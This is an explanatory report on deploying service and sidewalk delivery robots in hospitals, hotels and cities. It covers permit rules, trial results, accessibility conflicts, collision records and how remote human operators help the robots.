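The study does not show which of these differences mattered most. The medical units had more urgent work and more crowded corridors, and the post-natal unit had someone to load the robot. Any of these could explain much of the contrast, and they need different remedies. A quieter voice or a robot that gives way would make it seem less rude, but someone would still have to empty the cart. According to *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist*, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Aethon was using the findings to improve the robot's design.

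### Three Danish hospitals

More than a decade later, Tornbjerg Eriksen followed robots and staff around three Danish hospitals. She published the Odense results with the robotics researcher Leon Bodenhagen in 2023.

| Hospital | Robots and loads | Corridors | Who looked after the robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sønderborg | Two, with kitchen carts | Narrow and busy | Nobody in particular |
| Aabenraa | Eight TUGs, with kitchen carts | Some open spaces | A technician with other duties |
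| Odense | Two, with blood samples | Wide | The technical manager |

In Sønderborg, the robots towed carts through the basement. They could not fit into the lifts with a cart attached, so kitchen staff still brought each cart down from the kitchen and took it up to the ward.

A kitchen manager described that middle part in seven steps, but Tornbjerg Eriksen counted 28 when she followed a robot. The robot stopped when a porter drove too close. Then a healthcare worker stepped in front of it. It stood in the corridor for five minutes, flashing its lights and repeating a request to step back, while a kitchen worker with hot meals for patients waited behind it. Only two of the 16 kitchen staff knew about several of these extra steps.

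Something can go wrong at every step, so a longer list means more chances that the robot will need help. With a hypothetical 1% chance of needing human help at each step, a robot would complete a seven-step delivery unaided 93% of the time, but a 28-step delivery only 75% of the time. A manager who pictures only the seven steps could therefore greatly overestimate how often the robot will finish without help.

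Half of the kitchen staff preferred to work without the robots. Younger staff in particular often fetched the carts themselves because it was quicker. The porters gained nothing from the robots and had to drive slowly behind them in their trucks. Some put objects where the robots were supposed to leave their carts. The robot then stopped in the corridor to calculate another route, which held up the porters even more.

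In Aabenraa, staff liked the TUGs when they were running. But the software allowed only one robot at a time into certain areas, such as the cramped kitchen, so the others had to queue. Staff who did not know this rule saw a row of motionless robots and called the technician. He told Tornbjerg Eriksen that he often did nothing and the robots moved off by themselves after ten minutes.

Porters in a hurry for the lift also stopped the robots deliberately, by pressing their emergency stop buttons. A stop button has to be easy to reach and work for anyone, as on a robotic mower, which also lets people use it to jump a queue. If the robots then stood still with dirty dishes all day, a single evening worker could have the whole day's washing-up to do. The evidence from Aabenraa, mainly 15 interviews, is more limited than that from the other two hospitals because building work had taken most of the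 robots out of service and many staff were on holiday.

Odense had the best results. The technical manager, Esben Hansen, had built the two robots himself on bases from MiR. The robots saved staff about 8 km of walking and two and a half hours a day. His rule was to start work on any fault within five minutes, and he said he could deal with 95% of them from his phone. The laboratory staff knew whom to call and had no other responsibility for the robots. Hansen had also tried robots in the hospital's basement, among fast trucks, beds and bicycles, and decided it did not work.

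The robots in Odense may have succeeded for several reasons. Blood samples are small, so the robots towed no carts, and they had wide corridors and a dedicated manager. A hospital that copied only the manager might still have the same problems as Sønderborg. Employees may also have held back criticism because they liked Hansen. One complained to Tornbjerg Eriksen that the robots simply stopped, and that they sometimes stood face to face asking each other to step aside, but asked her not to tell Hansen.

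In *Odense University Hospital*, a customer story on the website of Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR), Hansen says that the robots have driven more than 8,000 km in five years "without a single incident". But Tornbjerg Eriksen watched the smaller robot drive into a stand of hand sanitiser and push it along. A woman who delivered the hospital's mail also told her that witnesses had seen the robot knock over her parked scooter and scatter the letters. Like many warehouse robots, the robots could not detect objects below a certain height. Both accounts could be true if the customer story counts only injuries as incidents.

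### How much time the robots save

Measurements of hospital robots remain scarce. *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* (2026), a study of a large teaching hospital in New England, cites a 2011 finding that the TUG shortened the time between a pharmacist's check of a medicine and its delivery. It also cites a trial in which Moxi, a delivery robot from Diligent Robotics, delivered medicines four times faster than before. However, the earlier delivery time came from staff anecdotes, and people who are tired of running errands may overestimate how long the errands take.

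The researchers then watched nurses work for 53 hours in the emergency department, intensive care, the units for patients before and after surgery, and a general ward. They had also planned to record how nurses used robots, but saw so few examples that they focused on the obstacles instead. They found 78, including technology that runs at a different pace from the nurses' work and shared equipment that nobody returns or restocks. They conclude that, for now, robots are best suited to background jobs. This agrees with the experience in Odense, but the study did not test a robot, so it cannot show how many of the 78 obstacles would stop a delivery.

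Faster delivery also does not necessarily save staff time. Suppose a nurse used to spend 10 minutes fetching a medicine. If the robot takes 20 minutes but needs only one minute of her attention, she saves nine minutes even though the medicine arrives later. If she has to free the robot from a crowded corridor, she may lose all nine. The Sønderborg kitchen staff lost time this way when a robot broke down and somebody had to find it and guide it back to its garage with a joystick.

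### The Henn na Hotel

Judging by the hospital robots, a machine with one simple job can do well in a prepared building, but the experience of Japan's Henn na Hotel shows that a simple job is not enough on its own. The hotel opened in 2015 at a theme park near Nagasaki, with robots in place of much of the usual staff. In January 2019, the Wall Street Journal reported that the hotel had retired more than half of its 243 robots.

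One of them was a doll-shaped voice assistant that stood in each room. It mistook a guest's snoring for speech and kept waking him to ask him to repeat himself. Someone who snores 12 times a minute for seven hours snores 5,040 times, so even an assistant that mistook only one snore in a thousand for speech would wake them about five times a night.

Robot dinosaurs checked guests in at reception. Human staff had to copy foreign visitors' passports, so only some guests could check in without staff. Two luggage carriers delivered suitcases, but they could reach only some of the rooms and failed when they got wet.

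All of these machines had narrow jobs. The voice assistant needed to handle only a short list of requests, such as switching off the light, but guests could say anything to it at any hour, and its microphone also picked up sounds that were not requests. The luggage carriers had little to interpret beyond a suitcase and a room number. They failed because the hotel had not given them a dry, passable route to every room. The dinosaur robots could handle most of a check-in, but because they could not do one of the steps, an employee had to return to the desk.

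Hotel delivery robots avoid some of these problems by giving the guest very little to do. With an Aethon hotel robot, the guest scans a QR code on their own phone and the robot's door opens. The robot only has to check the code, so it can't misunderstand speech. It operates the hotel's lifts and powered doors over Wi-Fi, much as the TUG does in a hospital. This description comes from the manufacturer and does not show how often deliveries succeed. The robot can still be delayed if the guest is unavailable, just as a TUG can be delayed by a nurse's absence.

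The hotel robot's task also looks narrower than the service the guest receives. A guest who wants a softer pillow or something for a headache still has to explain this to an employee, who decides what to send and puts it in the robot. The robot then only has to carry the closed compartment to the right room.

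## City permits and university campuses for sidewalk delivery robots

A company that runs delivery robots on public sidewalks does not own the ground they drive on, so it cannot make the changes a hospital can, such as connecting its lifts to the robot, moving a partition or paying somebody to unload the cart. Most of these sidewalk robots are electric vehicles about the size of a picnic cooler that carry meals and groceries from a shop or restaurant to a customer a mile or two away. Many US laws call them personal delivery devices.

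Cities restrict delivery robots to certain streets, speeds and times, usually through a permit, because companies cannot adapt the streets to their robots. A permit resembles an operational design domain, but a public authority writes it instead of the manufacturer. It also protects walking space as well as safety, so a robot can violate its permit even while driving safely.

### Three cities' conditions

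Boston is inviting companies to apply for small trials, and the City of Boston's *Sidewalk delivery robots* sets out some of the standards the city expects them to meet. Boston also held workshops in public libraries, where dozens of children met a robot and suggested how it should communicate with people.

San Francisco is much stricter. Section 794 of its Public Works Code allows robots on sidewalks only for research and development. The Board of Supervisors passed the rules in December 2017, according to San Francisco Public Works' *Autonomous Delivery Devices*.

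The D.C. Council's *Personal Delivery Device Act of 2018* allows commercial deliveries in Washington. The District Department of Transportation (DDOT) adds its own terms and summarises them in *Personal Delivery Devices*. The fleet limit in the table comes from DDOT's *District Department of Transportation Issues Two Additional Permits for Personal Delivery Devices* (2026).

| Condition | Boston | San Francisco | Washington |
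|---|---|---|---|
| Place | A couple of neighbourhoods at first | Zones for production, design and repair businesses, away from streets with many injuries | Sidewalks, crosswalks and alleys; zones of up to one square mile at first |
| Top speed | About 5 mph (8 km/h) | 3 mph (4.8 km/h) | 10 mph (16 km/h) |
| Weight | 150 lb (68 kg) with cargo | No limit | 90 lb (41 kg) without cargo |
| Hours | 5 a.m. to midnight | Applicant proposes them | No limit in the act |
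| Weather | Not in severe weather, such as a snow emergency | No limit | No limit in the act |
| Fleet | 12 robots at first | 3 per permit, 9 in the whole city | 25 per company for the first three months |
| Supervision | Company must be able to lock down and remove its robots | Operator within 30 feet (9 m) | Operator controls or monitors the robot |
| Reporting | None among the listed standards | Monthly, including collisions, malfunctions and complaints | Deliveries, routes, collisions, vandalism and hacking |

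The speed limits greatly affect a robot's stopping distance. With a reaction time of half a second and gentle braking at 2 m/s², a robot needs about 1.1 m to stop from 3 mph, 2.4 m from 5 mph and 7.2 m from 10 mph. If somebody steps out of a shop 2 m ahead, only the robot travelling at 3 mph stops in time.

A slower robot also takes longer to cross the road. On a street 36 m wide, it needs about 27 seconds at 3 mph but 16 seconds at 5 mph. A single speed limit for sidewalks and crosswalks therefore has to balance the safety of pedestrians against the risk from cars.

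San Francisco is the only one of the three to set a sidewalk width. The route must either leave a path for people with disabilities while the robot is there or have an effective width of six feet (1.83 m), excluding space taken up by obstacles such as trees and signs. A robot 60 cm wide would leave about 1.2 m of that, enough for a wheelchair, but on a sidewalk 1.2 m wide it would leave only 60 cm, which is too narrow.

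San Francisco Public Works' *Application for Revocable Temporary Occupancy Permit* (2025) requires a scaled drawing of every proposed route, showing the actual width of each sidewalk and crosswalk. Applicants must also submit an operating manual that explains how to bring the robot to a complete stop, and a list of everything the robot may carry.

Washington's act is the most specific about failure. A robot that loses its communication link must alert its operator and, if the operator cannot take control, stop off the roadway. This stopped state is a minimal risk condition in the sense used for automated cars. The requirement is demanding because a robot that loses its link halfway across a street has to finish the crossing or turn back without help.

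None of the three sets of rules specifies what the robot has to detect, whereas the European mower standard defines a cylinder that certain sensors must respond to. A delivery robot could therefore meet every numerical limit in the table and still fail to detect a white cane. Washington comes closest to addressing this, because a company must pass a field test of how its robots interact with pedestrians with disabilities before getting a permit. DDOT's announcement does not give the criteria for passing.

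### Robots as pedestrians under state law

Some states instead give robots the legal status of pedestrians. In Virginia, robots on public sidewalks have the same rights and responsibilities as people on foot, according to Arlington County's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDDs) in Arlington*. Their operators must carry at least $100,000 in liability insurance, compared with at least $1 million in San Francisco.

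Treating a robot as a pedestrian means it has to obey the same signals, so lawmakers don't have to write a new rule for every crossing. But pedestrian rules were written for people who can see and step aside, and were not meant to cover a lost radio link or a machine that weighs as much as an adult and cannot lift its wheels over a kerb.

Pennsylvania also classifies the robots as pedestrians. *Sharing the Sidewalk* (2023), a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that this raises odd questions, such as whether a robot's owner could sue over an impassable sidewalk. The researchers also note that state laws can override local ones. A city may therefore be unable to keep robots off sidewalks it knows are too narrow.

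The National Association of City Transportation Officials warned that uncoordinated services "could flood sidewalks with bots", according to Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* (2021).

### What the trials found

Washington's first pilot, from September 2016 to the end of 2017, allowed each company up to five robots, according to the D.C. Code's *Establishment of a personal delivery device pilot program* (2021). The rules kept the robots out of the Central Business District, as the D.C. Code's *Personal delivery device operation* (2026) shows. DDOT says it based its current permit terms on the pilot's results.

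In the broadest US trial, the startup Kiwibot ran its robots in Pittsburgh, Detroit, San José and Miami-Dade County in 2021. The Knight Foundation, a charity, paid for it. Howell, Steckler and Larco, who coordinated the trial, reported their findings in *Piloting sidewalk Delivery Robots in Pittsburgh, Miami-Dade County, Detroit, and San Jose*.

Pittsburgh's part of the trial is the best documented, because the Carnegie Mellon team observed it from June to December. The robots weighed 34 lb (15 kg) without cargo and had a top speed of 4 mph. Kiwibot first used one or two of them to map the area, then ran them with an employee walking nearby, and finally with only a remote operator. No more than three were active at once.

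The mapping ruled out much of one neighbourhood, Garfield, before any deliveries began, because the sidewalks there were cracked, blocked or missing. Kiwibot also kept the robots indoors during heavy rain and snow, and many of their routes followed wide or quiet sidewalks.

In *Pilot results*, Carey (2022) quotes a city official as saying that the pavement, snow and low light had made testing "fairly challenging". The official thought the robots would do better in denser places, such as college campuses.

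Axios' *Delivery robots aren't quite ready to roll* (2022) shows a Kiwibot trying to cross Michigan Avenue in Detroit. The walk signal on one wide road there was too short for the robots, and they could not use the median. At 4 mph, a robot crosses 36 m in 20 seconds, but only if it starts as soon as the signal changes and never stops for a turning car. Streetsblog USA's *‘Pedestrian Delivery Robots’ Have a Lot of the Same Challenges As … Pedestrians* (2022) reports that some robots in San José got stuck or tipped over at obstructions.

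In Miami-Dade, the limit was commercial because the robots could deliver only within 1.6 to 2.4 km, which left too few potential customers to interest many restaurants. In Pittsburgh, residents placed nine real orders in six months, and Kiwibot simulated 1,400 more to keep its robots moving. The trips for simulated orders are useful evidence about driving because the robots covered the same sidewalks, but they do not test whether a customer can find the robot and get the food out.

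### No injuries in 3,000 trips

Carey reports that the four pilots completed 3,000 trips without a reported pedestrian safety incident. Like a robot vacuum's run of successes with fake pet waste, this record is too short to show that incidents would be rare in a large fleet. A robot that averaged one incident per 1,000 trips would have a 5% chance of completing 3,000 without one. At that rate, a fleet of 50 robots each making ten trips a day would average one incident every two days.

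The record also depends on what counts as an incident. In Pittsburgh alone, *Sharing the Sidewalk* lists 17 incidents that involved other people. One robot collided with a seated café customer and one with a vehicle. Seven people kicked a robot, and three flipped one over or threw it into a dumpster. The difference could arise because a seated customer may not count as a pedestrian, even though the robot hit a person on the sidewalk.

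Nico Larco, who co-wrote the four-city report, was cautious about the result, telling Streetsblog USA that each city had fewer than ten robots and that some of their usual routes had very few people on them. His co-author Amanda Howell told the trade site Grocery Dive that city streets are far more complicated than the closed sites where companies had tested some robots. The researchers concluded that cities needed more pilots before setting up permanent programmes.

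The trials' failures are probably their most useful results. Broken pavement stopped robots in several cities, so a permit that names suitable streets is more useful than one that lets a company operate throughout the city. The trials provide little evidence about how the robots handle the hardest conditions, such as snow, because Kiwibot avoided them.

Carnegie Mellon researchers summarise four days of observations in Estonia, during which heavy snow trapped many delivery robots and passers-by freed some of them. Some people on social media complained that this help was unpaid work for the delivery company. If a robot regularly needs such help, the presence of passers-by is one of its operating conditions, although no permit requires them to be there.

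### Why campuses suit the robots

Many companies had started on university campuses, where one institution typically controls most of the paths and can approve a route, repair a step or withdraw permission without consulting a city council. Campus traffic is also usually light and slow. The buildings are close together, and thousands of students live near the places that sell them food, so a robot with a range of a mile or two can reach many customers.

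Pedestrians on a campus are also easier for robots to deal with. *Sharing the Sidewalk* notes that campuses have a more uniform population than a city and probably better-maintained paths, and that students may be more willing to accept robots. Students also see the same robots every day, whereas a visitor to a busy shopping street may be seeing one for the first time, while pushing a pram or holding a dog on a lead. In a Dutch trial with a remotely controlled robot, some people hurried away because of how their dogs reacted.

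Campuses are not free of danger, though. At Northern Arizona University, Gehrke and colleagues measured how narrowly people and delivery robots missed each other, in a study that *Sharing the Sidewalk* describes. They used post-encroachment time, the gap between the moment one traveller leaves a point and the moment another reaches it:

PET = t₂ − t₁

For example, if a robot clears the middle of a path while a cyclist riding at 5 m/s is still 6 m away, the post-encroachment time is 6 / 5, or 1.2 seconds. A smaller value means a closer call, and zero means a collision. The researchers also recorded sudden stops and swerves.

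The researchers found several moderate to severe conflicts and concluded that many encounters could have had a high probability of collision. Pedestrians and cyclists changed course to avoid the robots. The problems were slightly worse for cyclists, who also said they felt less comfortable sharing paths with robots. Because people moved out of the way, an injury log for the same campus could have been empty.

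### Whether a campus record applies to a street

Suppose a robot has one accident in 100,000 trips on wide, smooth paths and one in 1,000 on narrow, broken ones. On a campus where 1% of trips use the narrow, broken paths, it would have about 2 accidents in 100,000 trips. In a city where half the trips use them, it would have about 50. The city's accident rate would be about 25 times higher with the same robot, software and operators.

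A campus record is therefore good evidence about things that depend little on location, such as how reliably the brakes work or how often the wheels fail, but weak evidence about toddlers, dogs, kerb ramps and drivers turning across a crosswalk, because the robot meets fewer of them there. A company could make its record much more useful by breaking it down by type of path, so that a city could compare the accident rate on narrow sidewalks, for example, with conditions on its own streets.

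Starship ran a delivery service on the University of Illinois Chicago campus for more than a year, and the university then asked the city about extending it into the surrounding area, according to Grocery Dive. The city council approved a wider pilot in 2022. The City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council* describes the pilot as a small-scale trial with two-year permits and zones set out in the permit rules.

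Coco Robotics and Serve Robotics, not Starship, now deliver on Chicago's streets. Coco received its licence in November 2024 and Serve began in September 2025, according to CBS News' *Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots*. Starship's time on campus is not evidence of how well another company's robots brake or detect a person, though it may have shown the city that robot delivery was possible.

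### Chicago's residents object

In autumn 2025, more than 800 Chicagoans signed a petition to pause the pilot over safety and accessibility. Its organiser, Josh Robertson, said he had instinctively got out of the way when a robot came towards him with bright headlights. CBS News' *Chicago delivery robot pilot program expansion opposed by majority* later reported about 3,500 signatures from more than 55 of the city's ZIP codes.

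Daniel La Spata, who represents Chicago's 1st Ward on the city council, asked residents whether the companies should expand there. More than 750 people replied, and nearly 84% strongly disagreed with sharing the sidewalk with robots. That figure probably overstates the opposition, because people who feel strongly are more likely to answer such a survey. La Spata still blocked the expansion because of the responses. Coco could keep operating in the part of the ward it already served, according to Futurism's *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry*.

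Not everyone agrees with the petition. Carlotta Trevino, who lives on a street that Serve uses, told CBS News that the robots stop for people, move out of the way and obey the crossing lights. Her one complaint was that they take somebody's job.

In March 2026, a Serve robot hit a bus shelter in the West Town neighbourhood and scattered glass across the sidewalk. IBTimes Singapore's *Counting the Collisions* reports that a Coco robot hit another shelter in Old Town. Both companies accepted responsibility and paid for the repairs, and the city did not suspend the pilot.

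Too many robots in one place can also be a problem, even without a collision. CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026) describes complaints in September about sidewalk traffic jams after a group of Coco robots gathered. A cap on a company's fleet does not prevent this, because all its robots may be on the same block. San Francisco's code is better suited to the problem because it lets the public works director set a minimum distance between robots and limit how many test in the same area at once.

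Chicago's pilot ends in May 2027 unless the city council votes to continue it.

### Heavier robots in Washington

On 16 July 2026, DDOT announced permits for Serve and Coco to deliver food in the centre of Washington, an area that the first pilot had partly closed to robots. Robot.com, formerly Kiwibot, already had a permit. If Serve and Coco comply with their permit terms for three months, they may apply to expand their zones and fleets.

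World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, reports that the models used in San José weigh 100 lb (45 kg) empty for Coco and 161 lb (73 kg) for Serve. If the companies use the same models in Washington, both exceed the 90 lb limit in the 2018 act. Under Boston's standard, Coco's robot could carry up to 50 lb of cargo, while Serve's would be too heavy even when empty.

Washington has been raising its weight limit for delivery robots. BillTrack50's *B26-0245* (2025) summarises a bill that raises the limit to 275 lb (125 kg) without cargo and lets the transport department set a higher one. The bill also replaces an earlier temporary law on the same subject, and that law may have made the July permits possible. The council gave the bill its final reading on 22 September 2026.

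A heavier robot can have larger wheels, which cope better with broken pavement, and a wider base, which makes tipping less likely. Broken pavement and tipping both caused trouble for Kiwibot's small robots. But a 161 lb robot is harder for a passer-by to move when it breaks down, and it hits harder than a lighter one at the same speed. The results of the 2016–17 pilot may also apply less well to robots heavier than those it tested.

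### DoorDash's Dot and the bike lane

San José let Coco and Serve operate delivery robots before it had written any rules for them. The robots arrived in April 2026 under informal agreements, and there were 35 by the time the city presented its draft rules, according to San José Spotlight's *San Jose to develop regulations for delivery robots*. The draft limits robots to 5 mph on sidewalks and crosswalks, requires flags on smaller robots and gives each company a one-year permit. It sets no fixed cap on robots, but the city could refuse permits if it thought there were too many.

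The draft also covers Dot, a much larger robot from the delivery company DoorDash. Dot is about five feet (1.5 m) tall, weighs 350 lb (159 kg) and can travel at up to 20 mph in bike lanes. World Journal gives its range as five miles, compared with two for Coco's robot. Other things being equal, the longer range lets Dot serve an area about six times as large, which would solve the problem Kiwibot had in Miami-Dade.

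Higher speed makes the longer range practical. A five-mile trip takes an hour at 5 mph, by which time the food is cold, but only 15 minutes at 20 mph. At 20 mph, however, the robot overtakes ordinary cyclists. Amie Ashton, a former board chair of the Silicon Valley Bicycle Coalition, also warned that a slow or broken-down robot could trap cyclists behind it in a narrow lane with a barrier beside it, according to Sun Media, a Taiwanese news service.

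Nearby Fremont has set a lower speed limit. Sun Media reports that DoorDash planned to start there in September 2026 under a permit that runs until March and restricts Dot to 16 mph in bike lanes. With the same reaction time and braking as before, the lower limit would shorten Dot's stopping distance from about 24 m to 16 m. DoorDash must also explain the robots to cyclists and disability organisations.

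In San José, Dot would run as a separate one-year pilot. Ramses Madou, a manager in the city's transport department, said the city would extend the pilot only if it worked, and asked whether it would be "negatively affecting bicyclists". To answer that, the city will need to count near misses as well as injuries, as the researchers in Arizona did.

### Kerb ramps and collisions

Delivery robots, like wheelchair users, need smooth pavement, enough width and a ramp at each end of a crossing. Larco told Streetsblog USA that "the city has to be walkable" for the robots to work, and that a missing ramp stops a robot just as it stops a person.

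Delivery robots and wheelchair users both need kerb ramps. A ramp is often the only way for a wheelchair to leave the road, and it may be barely wider than the robot. If a robot waits on the ramp for the signal to change, somebody crossing towards it in a wheelchair has to stop in the road, while people on foot can step onto the kerb beside it. A speed limit would not help, because the robot may already be stationary and obeying the traffic signal.

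A draft ordinance in Miami-Dade County would bar delivery robots from crosswalks and wheelchair ramps, and from school zones at certain times, according to WLRN's *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County* (2026). Taken literally, the crosswalk ban would confine each robot to a single block. A workable version would let a robot cross but forbid it from waiting on the ramp, and would require it to check that the far ramp was clear before crossing.

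Not all disabled people oppose the robots. Sheri Burns, a disability advocate in San José, told World Journal that she worried about people who use wheelchairs and walkers, but that robots could also give residents with limited mobility more ways to get groceries. Officials in Chicago asked how a blind customer would open the robot. Cities have to consider that the robots can block some disabled people's routes and bring meals to others.

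In October 2025, an Uber Eats delivery robot made by Avride collided with a cyclist in a bike lane in Jersey City. He suffered a concussion and a broken collarbone, according to New Jersey's Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center (NJDOT BPRC). These robots weigh up to 55 lb (25 kg) and travel at no more than 5 mph, well within the limits of a typical permit. But the cyclist's own speed can cause a hard fall even if the robot is barely moving.

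NJDOT BPRC also cites a collision in West Hollywood between a delivery robot and a man with cerebral palsy. Sun Media reports that an Arizona resident sued Starship, alleging that one of its robots had knocked them down and fractured their spine. These cases show that serious injuries are possible, but estimating how often they happen would require knowing how many trips the robots made.

### Who enforces the permit

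San Francisco's rules are the easiest to enforce, because an employee has to stay within 30 feet of every robot and there can be only nine robots in the city. Public Works may also watch a test in person. A company that breaks the rules can face an administrative penalty of up to $1,000 a day for each violation. If the city revokes a company's permit, the company can never get another, which is probably the stronger deterrent.

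Having an employee walk with each robot would defeat the purpose of a commercial service, since the employee could carry the food. When remote staff replace that employee, the city depends much more on complaints and on the company's own records. DDOT tells residents to report dangerous robots to the company, using the contact details on the robot, and to include the time, place and serial number. Residents can also call the department.

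Bystanders can easily check some limits, such as speed. A robot covers 10 m in about 7.5 seconds at 3 mph, 4.5 seconds at 5 mph and 2.2 seconds at 10 mph, so anyone with a phone could time one and detect a serious breach. Limits on how long a robot may stand still are harder to check. Miami-Dade's draft would allow robots to stand on the sidewalk for up to 30 minutes and would fine operators up to $500 for violations, but few people will watch a parked robot for that long. The county could check immediately using the company's location data, if it had access to it.

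After the Jersey City collision, the robot appeared to be leaving immediately until a bystander stopped it. Without a witness, the cyclist might have had trouble identifying which company to complain to. The resource centre lists inconsistent incident reporting among the main gaps in how cities govern these robots.

Washington's act partly closes that gap. Companies must report the distance and route of each delivery and any collision, so the city can calculate collisions per mile and compare streets. But the companies supply both numbers themselves. A robot that brushes somebody's leg may not register a collision, and the person may not report it, so the city will probably learn of serious injuries more reliably than minor ones.

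Cities can also make permission easy to withdraw. In California, Glendale's council approved a one-year pilot for two companies with 30 robots each, under agreements that can be ended on 30 days' notice even if there has been no breach. Butcher reports in *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras* that one councilmember wanted the companies to respond faster when a robot broke down. San José's draft calls only for removal "within a reasonable amount of time", so a company and a person whose way is blocked could disagree about how long is reasonable.

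San Mateo County, south of San Francisco, requires permits for many mobile robots used in shops and other public-facing businesses in its unincorporated areas. The rules took effect on 29 October 2026, according to the National Law Review's *The Future Is Here!*. Each permit covers a particular robot at a particular location, and a trained supervisor must be on the premises while the robot works around the public. If a business has reason to believe that a robot has hurt a person or an animal, the business must stop using the robot immediately and report the incident within five business days. The rules exempt robots used only in private homes.

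## Remote human help behind autonomous robots

Someone in an office may be watching a delivery robot even when nobody walks beside it. Companies call this work supervision, assistance or remote control, but the terms overlap, so it is clearer to ask who decides what the robot does next and who moves it.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who moves the robot | If the link drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Remote person | Remote person | Nobody is steering, so the robot has to make itself safe |
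| Remote assistance | Robot, until it asks for help | Robot | Robot waits or falls back on a safe action |
| Monitoring | Robot, unless the person steps in | Robot | Robot carries on unwatched, or stops if its rules require it |

During a single trip, an employee monitoring a robot might see it stop at an obstacle, tell it which way to go, and finally steer it past with a joystick.

### One call for help

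Suppose a delivery robot finds a van parked across the kerb ramp it planned to use. A call for help could go like this:

1. The robot finds no route to the ramp, stops and sends a request. Other triggers might be a collision, or 30 seconds without progress.
2. An operator receives live video, the robot's position and the reason for the call. If the operator was busy with another robot, it takes a few seconds to understand the scene.
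3. The operator chooses one of the routes the robot has proposed, such as a driveway further along. If none of them works, the operator may take over the steering.
4. The robot checks the instruction against its own sensors, because a car may have turned into the driveway since the operator's picture left the camera.
5. The operator hands back control, and the robot confirms its position before it drives on.

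Handing control back to a robot can go wrong if the operator releases the joystick while the robot is still carrying out an older instruction. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* discusses a similar problem in robots directed by AI models. It argues that after requesting that an action be cancelled, the software must confirm that the action has stopped and that the robot's body is in a suitable holding state before sending a conflicting command.

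The operator's computer can send the robot a short message every tenth of a second, and the robot can treat several missing messages in a row as a lost link. It can then stop if it is on a wide sidewalk, but not if it is halfway across a road. If a home robot loses its link while an operator is steering it and it is holding a glass, it has to keep hold of the glass and stay upright. The fallback has to work without the operator, often in a situation where the robot already needed the operator's help.

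### Half a second of delay

The robot keeps moving while a command is on its way. At 1.5 m/s, it travels 0.75 m during a half-second delay.

The operator also needs time to react. If the half-second covers sending the video to the operator and the command back, and the operator takes another 0.7 seconds to respond, the robot travels 1.8 m before it starts to brake. Braking at 2 m/s² adds 0.56 m, for a total of about 2.4 m. An onboard system that reacts in 0.2 seconds stops the same robot in about 0.9 m. If a child steps out 1.5 m ahead, only the onboard system stops the robot in time.

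An operator can learn to allow for a steady delay by steering early, but a mobile connection whose delay jumps from 0.2 seconds to 1 second is much harder to handle. Driving more slowly helps in either case, since a robot moving at 0.5 m/s travels only 0.6 m in 1.2 seconds.

Remote staff are therefore better suited to choosing a route than to avoiding a collision.

### Kiwibot's workers in Colombia

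Kiwi Campus, the startup later known as Kiwibot, made more than 60,000 deliveries in two years around the University of California, Berkeley, according to The New York Times' *Burrito Delivered by Bot, as Long as Students Don’t Trap It* (2019). Descriptions differ on how much of that work the robots did alone.

The San Francisco Chronicle reported that workers in Colombia were operating the company's robots for $2 an hour, according to The Hustle's *Human-guided burrito bots raise questions about the future of robo-delivery*. The company's technology page, however, showed the robots using computer vision to cross streets and identify obstacles. Masters of Media's *What's in the box?* (2019) dates the Chronicle's article to 16 May 2019.

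The company had told at least some outsiders about these workers. According to a blog post by NVIDIA, which supplied the robots' computer, co-founder Felipe Chávez saw human input as the best way to avoid high-risk situations. Each worker looked after three robots, with a five-second delay.

A robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 7.5 m during a five-second delay, so nobody could steer it around a pedestrian remotely. If the five-second figure is right, the workers were probably giving directions while the robots avoided obstacles themselves, which is remote assistance. Saying that the workers "operated" the robots would then overstate their role, which a page of computer-vision videos understates.

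Later accounts did not settle the matter. NVIDIA wrote that engineers in Colombia would monitor and assist the robots for Kiwibot's launch in San José. In July 2020, Contxto, a Latin American technology site, reported that Kiwibot called its robot semi-autonomous and that the robot still needed supervision and remote control from Colombia. These descriptions fit every row of the table above, although the robots would respond very differently to a lost connection in each case.

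### A safety record that belongs to two parties

Suppose a robot completes 1,000 trips without an accident, and remote operators intervene 50 times. The company can truthfully report the accident-free record, but that record measures how safely the robot and its operators performed together.

To estimate how the robot would have done alone, let q be the probability that an intervention prevented an accident. The expected number of accidents without help is

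50 × q

If nearly all the calls were about locked gates and blocked ramps, q might be 2%, which gives one accident. If many were about approaching cars, q might be 40%, which gives 20. The public record would be the same in both cases. The company could narrow the range by simulating what the robot would have done next in each call, but an outsider who knows only the number of trips could not.

Assuming at most one intervention per trip, the other 950 trips show what the robot can do without one. But they were probably easier than average, because the 50 trips with interventions include the ones with the hardest moments.

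Interventions can also make a robot look worse than it is, because a nervous operator may take over when the robot was about to solve the problem itself. In that case, q is close to zero and the 50 calls mostly reflect the operator's caution.

The missing information matters when the help becomes less reliable. If a fleet makes 1,000 trips a day with the same rate of calls, and 1% of calls go unanswered, it has one unanswered call every two days. If q is 20%, a fleet that had no accidents while every call was answered would now have one about every ten days.

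When Epoch AI, a research institute, assesses what autonomous robots can do, it leaves out robots that follow scripted or teleoperated routines.

### How many robots one person can help

The number of robots per operator depends on how often they call and how long each call takes. If a robot calls every 20 minutes and needs two minutes of help, it takes up 10% of an operator's time. With three robots per person, as at Kiwi, the chance that at least one of the other two already needs help when a robot calls is about

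1 − 0.9² = 19%

With ten robots per person, it rises to 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. These figures assume that the calls are independent, but a snowfall or a failed traffic light can make many robots call at once. A ratio of robots to people that works on an ordinary day may therefore be too high when help matters most.

Companies have a reason to assign more robots to each worker when wages are higher. At $2 an hour and three robots per worker, help costs about 67 cents per robot per hour. A worker paid $20 an hour would have to look after 30 robots to match that. At the rate of calls assumed here, 30 robots would keep three people fully busy. For one operator to handle all 30 and be no busier than with three, each robot would have to call a tenth as often.

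### Steering NEO through a chore

1X has told buyers about NEO's remote sessions since the launch on 28 October 2025, when *NEO Home Robot Order Today* offered a "1X Expert" for chores the robot doesn't know. 1X says on its product page, *NEO*, that the robot "works autonomously by default". On its order page, 1X promises basic autonomy at delivery and an expert who can "remotely supervise its actions" during more complex tasks.

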